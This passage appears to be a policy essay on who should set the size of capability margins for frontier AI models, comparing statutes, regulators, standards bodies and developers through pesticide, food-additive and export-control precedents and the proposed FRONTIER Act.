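# Who should set the size of AI capability margins: legislatures, regulators, standards bodies or developers

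## What a capability margin is and who could set its size

In rules for advanced AI models, a capability margin is the distance between the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and the lower test result at which a model becomes subject to extra duties. The dangerous capability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the duties might include tighter security around the model, limits on who may use it, or a delay to its release. Rules can include a margin because tests often miss part of what a model can do, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Estimates of how large the margin needs to be change within months, which raises the question of whether a legislature, a regulator, a standards body or the developer should set it.

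### Thresholds, elicitation and margins

The danger point is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which lawmakers or developers want duties or safeguards to begin. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares it with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, while risk is what people care about but nobody can yet estimate it well for AI. Capability is more closely related to danger than compute is and easier to assess than risk, and it has become the usual choice in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish their thresholds,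 tests and safeguards for severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the promises in these documents as "if-then commitments", meaning that particular safeguards follow if a model reaches the threshold.

Capability thresholds usually start as written descriptions rather than scores. For example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Someone has to turn that description into tests and a pass mark before anyone can measure how far below the threshold a system is.

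Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). It matters because models fail tests for trivial reasons. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives three examples in its guidelines for evaluators: the surrounding software cuts off part of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds although a little fine-tuning would remove the refusal, or the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. METR tells evaluators to fix such "spurious" failures or count the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, still count in the score once evaluators have made an honest attempt to fix them, though a fix may emerge within months. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical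 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach, but concedes that how much effort is enough remains an open question, since further improvement is always possible.

An elicitation gain is the rise in a model's measured capability from better elicitation, without training a new model. The gain can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that METR found elicitation made more difference than the model version on some tasks that models do on their own over many steps.

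A capability margin therefore has to allow both for ability that testers failed to bring out and for ability that somebody adds later. The developer may improve the model between rounds of testing, or a malicious or reckless outsider may do so, particularly if the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are stolen. METR (2024) gives both as reasons for a margin. Outsiders need little money for this. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the cost of fine-tuning at typically under 1% of the original training cost. They concluded that evaluators should treat any measured capability as a lower bound, and that developers could use a "safety buffer", their term for a margin.

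### A worked example

Suppose lawmakers want duties to begin at 60 points on a test of a dangerous capability. A developer tests a new model, which scores 52. Three months later, the same model scores 61 with better tools, an elicitation gain of 9 points. Under a margin of *m* points, duties start at 60 − *m*.

| Margin | Duties start at | At the first test (52) | Three months later (61) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
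| 0 | 60 | No duties | Past the threshold, with no safeguards in place |
| 5 | 55 | No duties | Past the threshold, with no safeguards in place |
| 10 | 50 | Duties apply | Past the threshold, with safeguards already in place |

Under a margin of 0 or 5, the duties apply only if somebody tests the model again, and by then the public may have had it for three months. The smallest margin that covers this model is 8, which puts the trigger at 52. A rule-maker who expected gains of 9 points would still want a margin of 9, because a model that scored 51 would fall below a trigger of 52 and later reach 60.

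If a model's first score *s* is below the threshold *T* minus the margin *m*, and its later gain *g* is no larger than *m*, then *s* + *g* stays below *T*. So if the margin is at least as large as the largest later gain, no dangerous model escapes the duties. But the rule-maker must pick *m* before anyone knows *g*.

If the margin is too narrow, a dangerous model goes into use without safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can partly correct the mistake. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised that if a deployed model proved to be under-elicited and able to pass the tests for dangerous capability, the company would halt deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. A developer that has published its model's weights for anyone to download cannot take these steps.

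If the margin is too wide, developers take on duties for models that never become dangerous. Suppose a second model scores 50 and never gets past 54, whatever anyone tries. Under a margin of 10, its developer bears the full cost of compliance, and the regulator spends staff time checking it. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the same tradeoff for compute, where a threshold set well below the most advanced models gives a large margin of safety but is also the most likely to burden harmless ones.

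How burdensome a wide margin is depends on what it triggers. In its example protocol for testing whether models can do harm autonomously, METR (2024) suggests that the right response to crossing an early-warning level is often to pause and build better tests, rather than take expensive measures against a risk that may not exist. A 10-point margin is much easier to defend if it triggers another round of testing than if it blocks a release. Several developers already faced this situation in 2025, when they announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

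### Units

The example uses test points, the most direct unit, since a tester reads them straight off the result. But five points on one test may represent more capability than five on another, as Davidson and colleagues observe. Tests also need replacing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes developers writing harder tests once models score so well on the old ones that the results no longer distinguish the models. A statute that fixed a margin of 10 points would have to name the test, and would probably still be in force after the test had been replaced. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, also found that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Points therefore suit a body that controls the test, which for now usually means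 the developer. A standards body could take over that role if it maintained a common test.

A margin can instead be a multiple of effective training compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Davidson and colleagues convert a gain into this unit by measuring the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, first without the enhancement and then with it. They estimate the compute *C′* that an unenhanced model would need to match the second result, and divide *C′* by *C*. A ratio of 5 means the enhancement improved performance as much as training with five times the compute would have.

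For its 2023 margin, Anthropic aimed for a 6x buffer in effective compute. It promised to test after every 4x rise, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model that just misses the trigger has about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. After a 4x rise it has at most two-thirds, so training can continue while the evaluators work. For compute thresholds in regulation, Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude to cover later enhancements.

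A legislature could write a compute multiple such as "6x" or "10x" into a statute without naming any test. The weakness is that converting capability gains into compute multiples gives very different results on different benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the same fine-tuning was worth a 5-fold increase in training compute on one mathematics benchmark and a 1,700-fold increase on another, and they called some of their figures implausibly high. Enforcing a compute multiple also requires technical staff and access to the developer's training records, so a legislature that chose the multiple would still depend on a regulator or an auditor to apply it.

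A margin could also be measured in time. METR asks what a model could plausibly do after "n months of elicitation effort". In the worked example the model gained 9 points in three months, so a three-month margin would equal 9 points. If the pace doubled, the same three months would equal 18 points, and nobody would have to amend the rule. That is attractive for a legislature that can revisit a statute only every few years. But it also shifts much of the decision to whoever measures the pace, and honest forecasters can disagree widely about that.

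### Three decisions

Different bodies could decide whether the rules require a margin, choose the method for calculating it, and produce the number. A legislature could require a margin, and a regulator could define it as the largest elicitation gain that testers recorded on comparable models over the past year. The developer or its auditor would then calculate the figure, which might be 9 for the model above. If the largest recorded gain rose to 14 the following year, the margin would widen without a vote.

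Existing arrangements differ in who makes these decisions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires a margin and lists what it must allow for, but leaves its size to the developer. In 2023, Anthropic made all three decisions itself and could revise them with its board's approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, which allows for moving the alert threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

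The choice of method is partly political because measurement can't determine whether it is better to miss more dangerous models or to impose duties for more harmless ones. METR lists what a developer must settle before it can map test scores to safeguards: how much risk is tolerable, how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe, and how far to adjust the score for later improvement. The margin belongs to the last item, but its size also depends on the first. If the margin equals the median past gain, and the future resembles the past, half of all models will gain more than it allows for. If it equals the largest gain on record, few dangerous models will be missed, but developers will have duties for many harmless ones.

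No one has a proven formula for the size of the margin. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that no method exists for predicting how much further training separates the first warning signs from the dangerous capability, or whether there is any gap at all. It proposes requiring developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing them. METR adds a later check that works whichever body chose the margin. A second team tries to raise the model's score and compares the result with the first team's projection.

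### The four candidates

A legislature can set the size of the margin in a statute. Its elected members are then accountable for that number, which is the same for every developer, but they have to pass another act to change it.

A regulator can set the margin if a statute gives it the power to. A US agency would normally use notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it proposes a binding rule, takes public comments and issues a final version with reasons. In the EU, the Commission can adopt a delegated act, which amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. The AI Act already requires the Commission to update the Act's compute thresholds this way.

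A standards body, or the experts who draft a code of practice, can set the margin in a technical document. The document binds developers who sign up to it, or all developers once a law or rule cites it (incorporation by reference). A variant of this approach uses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess developers' safety practices.

A developer can choose its own margin and disclose it in its safety framework. It knows the model best but also has the most to lose from a wide margin. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

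### What enacted law contains

None of the three best-known laws on advanced AI appears to fix a numerical capability margin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. None of these figures is a score on a capability test, so there is no numerical capability threshold below which to set a margin. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulation more often relies on thresholds of compute, revenue or spending, and urges that any threshold in law stay open to change.

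The EU's compute figure works partly like a margin because it covers models before anyone has shown them to be dangerous, but it does not specify how far below a dangerous capability those models are. The finding rests only on published descriptions of the three laws, not on a survey of every statute in force, and a law passed in 2026 could contain a numerical margin.

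## The case for writing the number into statute

None of the best-known AI laws fixes a capability margin, so the case for a statutory one rests on general arguments and on numbers legislatures have fixed in other fields. Three examples from US law are useful tests of that case. Pesticide law has a tenfold safety margin for children, which has lasted thirty years. Food law has a zero limit on additives that cause cancer, and Congress eventually had to exempt pesticides from it. Export law had a limit on computer speed, which a desktop machine exceeded within two years.

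### What a fixed number offers

Training an advanced model takes months of preparation, and so do some of the duties a margin might trigger, such as better security around the model's weights. A developer can plan for the margin if it knows the figure will be 10 points, but it has to guess if a regulator can change the figure halfway through training.

Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, which SB 53 added in 2025, the state's Department of Technology advises each year on which developers the law should cover. It must consider how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute figure suits these aims because developers decide how much compute to use before they start training. A capability margin gives less notice. Developers know in advance how far below the threshold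 their duties begin, but they can't measure a model's score until the model exists.

A statutory number also treats developers alike. When an official sets the margin case by case, two models with the same score can end up with different duties because one company had better lawyers. A legislature can still treat some developers differently, but it has to do so in the text of the law, as SB 53 does by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

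The size of the margin is partly a political choice, and supporters of a statutory number want it made by legislators, whom voters can remove. Engineers can estimate a one-in-ten chance of a gain larger than 9 points, but they have no special standing to decide whether the public should accept that risk.

Lobbying is a less clear-cut argument for a statute. A regulator of advanced AI would oversee a handful of companies, rely on them for data and meet their staff far more often than it met anyone else. A company that wanted a narrower margin would have to persuade only a few officials, in meetings that hardly anyone follows, but it would have to win votes in public to change a statute.

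But companies lobby legislatures too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (September 2025) lists how legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Writing the number into statute moves much of the lobbying to before the vote and makes the number harder to change afterwards, whether it is good or bad.

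Courts would probably also find "10 points" easier to apply than "an adequate margin", but they would still have to decide what the model scored. Suppose duties start at a score of 50. A developer that put little effort into elicitation could honestly report 48 for a model from which a better team would get 52. Unless the statute also specifies whose test counts and how hard the testers must try, the parties would dispute the score instead of the margin.

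### How California kept the decision

California's legislators have twice considered letting someone else adjust the scope of an AI law, but neither proposal became law. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to update by regulation which models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without regard to how people would use them, and he wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself".

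An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General a similar power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (July 2025), describes a version that defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2027, the Attorney General could replace that definition by regulation, and the statutory figure would apply until the Attorney General did so. But the Attorney General could not extend the definition to poorly resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, without a new act. If the Attorney General concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the legislature with a proposal.

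By September, legislators had struck the power. Instead, under section 22757.14, the Department of Technology recommends each year whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list of factors to consider is almost the same as in the Attorney General's version, but the department submits a report and the legislature decides whether to act on it. The bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also leave smaller developers to the legislature, stating that "additional legislation may be needed" if their models become dangerous.

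SB 53's figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million fit the case for statute well, but they determine which developers have duties, not the size of a capability margin. The law leaves capability thresholds, the closest it comes to a margin, to large developers, who must publish how they define and assess them. According to the committee's September analysis, the department may recommend coverage criteria based on capabilities, so a capability score could still enter the statute.

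The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology took public input until the end of May 2026. In August, the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filed report.

Even if the legislature acts promptly, the process is slow by the standards of AI testing, where the model in the worked example gained 9 points in three months. If the department recommends a new definition on the due date and the legislature passes it in 2027, an ordinary California bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation. An urgency bill can take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

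### The tenfold margin for children

The closest thing to a statutory capability margin is in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which governs how much pesticide may remain on food. Regulators start from a dose that harmed no animals in a study, say 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They usually divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 1 milligram. The Act adds another tenfold margin for infants and children, which lowers the figure to 0.1 milligrams. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may use a different margin "only if, on the basis of reliable data," that margin will be safe for infants and children.

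The reasons for this margin resemble those for a capability margin. It allows for harm before and after birth, and for gaps in the data on toxicity and exposure. Congress also settled the political question of whether the agency could weigh children's safety against cost. Valerie Watnick, a law professor who has studied the Act, told the Zicklin School of Business' *What A Zicklin Prof’s Research Taught Us* (2026) that the Act barred this for most pesticides.

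Several audits have counted how often EPA kept the default. The largest with a full breakdown is a 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) reviewed 59 later risk assessments and summarised earlier counts by Consumers Union and the National Research Council. Naidenko works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for tighter pesticide limits. *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises a newer audit that Watnick and Sarah Beaumont published in October 2025.

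| Audit | What it counted | Tenfold margin applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 decisions on organophosphate insecticides | 13 (16%) |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | 5 (8%) |
| GAO, 2013 | 412 decisions, 1996–2012 | 89 (22%) |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 41 other pesticides, long-term exposure through food | 3 (7%) |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 12 organophosphates | 11 (92%) |
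| Watnick and Beaumont, 2025 | Over 700 decisions, 2006–2024 | 15% |

The audits cover different pesticides and sometimes overlap, so the percentages don't form a trend. But outside Naidenko's group of organophosphates, EPA usually departed from the number Congress wrote. GAO counted 251 decisions in which EPA removed the extra margin, 57 in which it cut the margin to threefold, and 12 in which it raised it to thirtyfold.

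EPA says the exception works as intended. It told GAO that it removes the extra margin if the data are complete and show either no particular danger to the young or a danger only at a well-defined dose. For pyrethroid insecticides, for example, EPA cited strong evidence that infants and children are no more sensitive than adults. If manufacturers respond to a tenfold default by doing the missing studies, the default has served its purpose even when it no longer applies. Consistent with this, EPA kept the tenfold margin for 11 of the 12 organophosphates because it was uncertain about their effects on the developing brain.

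Critics think the agency has been too willing to accept evidence for lowering the margin. Their best example is chlorpyrifos, the twelfth organophosphate. EPA applied the tenfold margin in 2016 and removed it in 2017, after a change of administration, citing an unpublished rat study from a company that makes the pesticide. Naidenko notes that EPA's explanation was a single paragraph. GAO found that EPA's office for children's health took no part in the decisions to lower the margin. All five academic experts GAO interviewed had concerns about how clearly the agency explained those decisions, while the industry experts found the explanations adequate. A count of decisions can't show which side is right, because it doesn't distinguish reductions justified by good data from those won by lobbying.

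The number did not keep EPA out of court either. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that EPA had not explained why it used less than the default in some of its assessments of dichlorvos, another pesticide. The agency kept its threefold margin and wrote a longer explanation, conceding that the "short-hand" it had used earlier "hid rather than elucidated its reasoning". Watnick and Beaumont found that courts accepted EPA's technical judgement in most such cases.

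The case of the pesticide chlorpyrifos shows that a firm statutory standard can still force an agency to act. In *Lulac v. Michael S. Regan*, another appeals court found that EPA had spent more than a decade collecting evidence of harm and avoiding a decision. It gave the agency 60 days to either set limits it could find safe or revoke all the existing ones. EPA revoked them, and in 2023 a third appeals court set the revocation aside. The dispute was about the Act's general test, "reasonable certainty" of no harm, rather than the number ten.

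On this record, both the number and the unit held up. A tenfold margin multiplies whatever the latest study finds, so it doesn't go out of date when scientists replace the study. Congress has not needed to amend it, because the exception lets EPA set a different margin. The weak point is how EPA has used that exception. Although Congress chose the starting figure and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to lower it, EPA chose the final figure in 323 of the 412 decisions. A legislature that copied this design for AI would share the decision with a regulator.

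### Zero tolerance and better instruments

Congress added the Delaney Clause to food law in 1958 for food additives and in 1960 for colour additives. The clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, with no exception for small doses or small risks.

In 1958, zero meant an amount too small for instruments to detect. The American Council on Science and Health (2012), an advocacy group opposed to the clause, points out that later instruments could detect minute traces of almost anything, so the clause became far stricter without any change to its text. It adds that for decades regulators mostly avoided enforcing the clause as written.

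The clause applied to pesticides because the law treated their residues in processed food as additives. EPA could not register a cancer-causing pesticide that became concentrated in processed food and left a detectable residue, according to the agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson. EPA tried to replace the zero limit with "negligible risk", generally meaning no more than one extra case of cancer per million people over a 70-year life.

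The courts refused to allow a negligible-risk exception to the clause. In 1987 one appeals court rejected FDA's attempt to make one for a colour additive, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". In 1992 another ruled against EPA on pesticides. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* summarises that ruling as saying that only Congress could change the provision. The clause was a success for anyone who wants a statute to leave little room for dispute.

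Congress did not change how the Delaney Clause applied to pesticide residues until 1996. Earlier attempts at repeal failed, according to the Cato Institute's *Good Bye Pesticide*, partly because defenders of the clause could easily attack any politician who supported repeal. After the 1992 ruling, EPA agreed to phase out some fungicides that food processors depended on, and the processors asked Congress for relief, expecting to give something up in return. The result was the Food Quality Protection Act, which put pesticide residues under the standard of reasonable certainty and added the tenfold margin for children. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* stresses that the Act did not repeal the Delaney Clause, which still applies to other additives.

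That is why FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from food and ingested drugs in January 2025. FDA found in its order (Federal Register, 2025) that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. It described the ban as "a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). The law firm Covington noted in *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025) that some other countries still allow certain uses of the dye, and that manufacturers have until January 2027 to comply for food and January 2028 for drugs.

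The dye also shows that an agency can delay applying a rigid rule. FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of thyroid tumours in rats, but left the permission for food in place for another 35 years, acting only after campaign groups petitioned it. The clause dictated what the agency had to do after finding that an additive caused cancer, but left it a great deal of control over when to make that finding.

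The unit failed here because it tied the limit to what instruments could detect. The amendment procedure made this worse, because only Congress could fix the problem, and it took 38 years to do so for pesticides. An AI statute could repeat the mistake if it imposed duties on any model that gave "any measurable help" with building a weapon. As elicitation improved, testers would find measurable help in more models, including ones that helped barely more than a search engine, and the rule would tighten without anyone deciding that it should.

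### The speed limit on exported computers

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997, is the closest precedent to AI in how fast the technology was changing. It set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for computers exported to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. Exporters of faster computers had to notify the Commerce Department, and they needed a licence if any of several agencies objected within ten days. The President could raise the limit without a new act, but only by sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

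| Limit in MTOPS | Announced | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | March 2001 |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 |

In 1997, 2,000 MTOPS was well beyond an ordinary personal computer. In August 1999, Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded that threshold. In July, President Clinton had proposed raising it to 6,500, but the waiting period ran until January, so for several months the law treated a computer for home and office use as a possible military asset.

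The limit never really caught up. When 6,500 came into force, the administration was about to announce 12,500, and it announced 28,000 in the month 12,500 took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in late 2000, so the last two changes in the table took about two months instead of six. Overall, the limit rose 95-fold in a little over four years.

All three parts of this rule had problems. The number was an absolute speed, but computers were quickly getting faster. The procedure was much lighter than passing a new statute but still too slow. The unit also became outdated, because it measured single machines while buyers were learning to link many cheap ones together. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with a different measure of performance.

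The 180-day wait is the most worrying detail for capability margins. It was already too long for computers, and an ordinary California bill would take twice as long in the example above. But Congress had fixed a level of performance, which every new generation of machines was bound to pass. A capability margin is a distance, so it goes out of date only if elicitation gains get larger or smaller, and in principle they could stay about the same size while models improve.

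### A default with an exception

Defenders of statutory numbers can reply that legislatures can avoid the worst of this rigidity. The Delaney Clause allowed no exceptions, and the export limit could change only after a waiting period. The children's margin, by contrast, is a default that regulators can depart from when the evidence supports it, and the number itself has stayed in place for thirty years.

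An AI statute could work the same way. Suppose the danger point is 60 and, by law, duties begin 10 points below it unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. A developer whose comparable models had never gained more than 4 points after release could ask for a margin of 5, which would start its duties at 55. If the regulator had records of a 14-point gain, it could widen the margin to 14, and duties would begin at 46. Without reliable data, the margin would stay at 10. An agency with no default in statute may be unable to justify any number while the evidence is poor, and developers would have no duties in the meantime.

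This is the strongest version of the case for statute, though it loses some of the advantages of a fixed number. The pesticide record suggests that exceptions would be common. If they are, developers have less notice, two similar models can again face different duties, and companies have a reason to lobby the regulator. A statute could limit these problems by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and the data behind them, and by requiring evidence from someone other than the developer.

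The evidence is a harder problem. A good study of how a chemical affects young rats stays useful for a long time because the effect doesn't change from year to year, but a study of elicitation gains on last year's models may be of little use for this year's, particularly if people have found new ways to use them. An exception that was justified when the regulator granted it could leave a dangerous model without safeguards a few months later, so it would need an expiry date even if the default had none.

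The legislature would also do better to set the default as a multiple of effective compute or a number of months of elicitation effort, rather than in test points. Either would last longer, for the same reason that "tenfold" has lasted.

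## The case for leaving the number to a regulator

Congress wrote a tenfold margin into pesticide law, but EPA still chose the final margin in most cases. Supporters of delegation want the legislature to write only an instruction, such as "an adequate margin", and let a regulator set the size and revise it. Several bills that members of Congress published in the second half of 2026 would create an AI regulator that might do this. No such regulator has yet set a capability margin, but US air and water laws show what agencies do when Congress requires a margin without specifying its size.

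### What a regulator can see and do

A regulator can demand, in confidence, test results that companies have commercial and security reasons not to publish, and can pool them. Suppose five developers each record how much their models' scores rose after the first round of testing, and their largest gains over the past year were 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 points. Without the pooled results, the developer that saw a gain of 4 would think a margin of 5 was cautious, because it would not know that another developer's model had gained 14.

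A regulator with its own testers can also check developers' scores. If government testers repeat a developer's tests on several models and regularly get scores 4 points higher, the regulator can allow for the difference in the margin or require better testing.

An agency also has to give reasons, which a legislature doesn't. When a US agency issues a rule, it must explain its choice and answer significant objections, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is poor. This is harder when the evidence is confidential, because courts generally expect an agency to disclose the data behind a proposal so that others can criticise it. The regulator could publish the five gains without naming the models, although the industry is so small that people might guess which model each gain came from.

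A regulator can change the number without new legislation. Congress has been slow even with bills that have support. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Much of the public campaign for AI regulation is about whether government or companies should set safety standards. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. This is an argument against developers choosing their own margins, but it doesn't settle whether Congress or an agency should choose them instead.

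### How long a rule takes

Notice-and-comment rulemaking has few legal steps, but staff start collecting evidence and estimating costs long before the public sees a proposal. The White House usually reviews an important rule twice. The durations below are illustrative, and the brisk timetable assumes that staff already know what they want to propose and that few people object.

| Step | Brisk | Ordinary |
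| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff gather evidence and draft a proposal | 6 weeks | 12 months |
| The White House reviews the proposal | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| The agency publishes it and takes comments | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| Staff answer the comments and revise the rule | 7 weeks | 10 months |
| The White House reviews the final version | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Developers wait for the published rule to take effect | 4 weeks | 2 months |
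| Total | 27 weeks | 32 months |

The ordinary column does not overstate how long rules take. A 2009 GAO report found that the 16 federal rules it followed took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen.

An agency can issue a rule without first proposing it and taking comments if it has "good cause", for example because delay would harm the public. Agencies do this fairly often, but courts read the exception narrowly. A routine yearly update to the margin probably wouldn't qualify, but a sudden jump in elicitation gains might, particularly if the regulator could point to a specific model that was about to become dangerous.

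### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, shows in detail how Congress might delegate the decision. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would make rules through notice and comment. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and then review them at least once a year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". It lists two more rulemakings with the same deadline, one on licensing independent verification organisations and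 one defining which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties.

On the brisk timetable, an agency would publish a final rule after 161 days. A 180-day deadline is therefore just about possible for one rule, but a new office would have to write three at once while hiring the people to write them. Agencies faced similar deadlines under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. Three years after it passed, they had missed about six in ten of the rulemaking deadlines that had come due, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

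The bill's rulemaking provisions don't mention a capability margin, but they have an obvious place for one. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies "risk thresholds" and assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements must address both. A rule could therefore require developers to add the largest elicitation gain on comparable models over the past year to each new model's score, and to apply safeguards if the total reaches the threshold. The model in the worked example scored 52, so a recorded gain of 9 would bring its total to 61, and its developer would have to apply safeguards before release.

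Developers could challenge that rule by arguing that the bill lets the Under Secretary specify what a framework must discuss but leaves developers to choose the threshold and margin. A requirement to disclose and justify a margin would be harder to challenge than a requirement to use 10 points. If Congress wants the regulator to choose the size, the bill should say so.

A margin would also fill a gap in the bill's rules on model changes. The bill counts a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples include releasing the weights and enabling fine-tuning. The rule doesn't cover capability gains from users finding better ways to prompt a model, because the developer hasn't changed anything. Only a margin set in advance, or a separate duty to retest, would account for those gains.

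Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027. The rule on frameworks would be due by 30 June, and existing large developers would have to publish their frameworks by the start of 2028. If testers discovered in August 2027 that gains had doubled, the law would allow the regulator to start a revision at once, and on the brisk timetable it could be in force by the following spring. The law would also allow the regulator to wait for the annual review. In that case the revision might not start until June 2028, and on the ordinary timetable it would take effect in early 2031.

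### A power that works in one direction

The Under Secretary would have less power over the figures that determine which developers have duties. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and had over $50 million in revenue, during the past three years. The Under Secretary would review these figures, and the higher ones for very large developers, at least every two years, but could only increase them. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication of the final rule.

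The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the figures, which means fewer companies have duties, but not lower them. This stops the agency from extending its reach to smaller companies without asking Congress, much as the earlier version of SB 53 stopped California's Attorney General. But the Act also tells the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build dangerous models with less compute. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute figure, which the Act does not allow.

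For a capability margin, the effect of a one-way power depends on which number it covers. Increasing the margin lowers the trigger, the score at which duties begin, so it has the opposite effect to increasing the trigger. In the example below, the threshold is 60 points and the margin starts at 10, so duties begin at a score of 50. The regulator wants the margin to equal the largest recorded gain.

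| What the regulator may do | Largest gain rises to 14 | Largest gain falls to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only raise the trigger | Trigger stays at 50 | Trigger rises to 56 |
| Only widen the margin | Trigger falls to 46 | Trigger stays at 50 |
| Either | Trigger falls to 46 | Trigger rises to 56 |

If Congress also applied the bill's existing restriction to the trigger, the regulator could relax the trigger after reassuring evidence but couldn't tighten it after worrying evidence. A model that scored 48 and later gained 14 points would cross the threshold without safeguards, and only a new act could prevent a repeat.

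Giving the regulator power only to widen the margin would be safer, and the Safe Drinking Water Act offers a precedent. When EPA revises a contaminant limit under the Act, the new limit must protect health at least as well as the old one. But a regulator with this power could never undo a mistaken widening, so it might hesitate to widen the margin on early evidence, when widening would be most useful. Letting the regulator move the margin both ways, but requiring stronger evidence to narrow it, would avoid this problem.

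The bill's 180-day wait, which would also be too long for a margin, applies only to the coverage figures. A margin in the framework rules could take effect 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it counted as a major rule.

### The bills of November and December 2026

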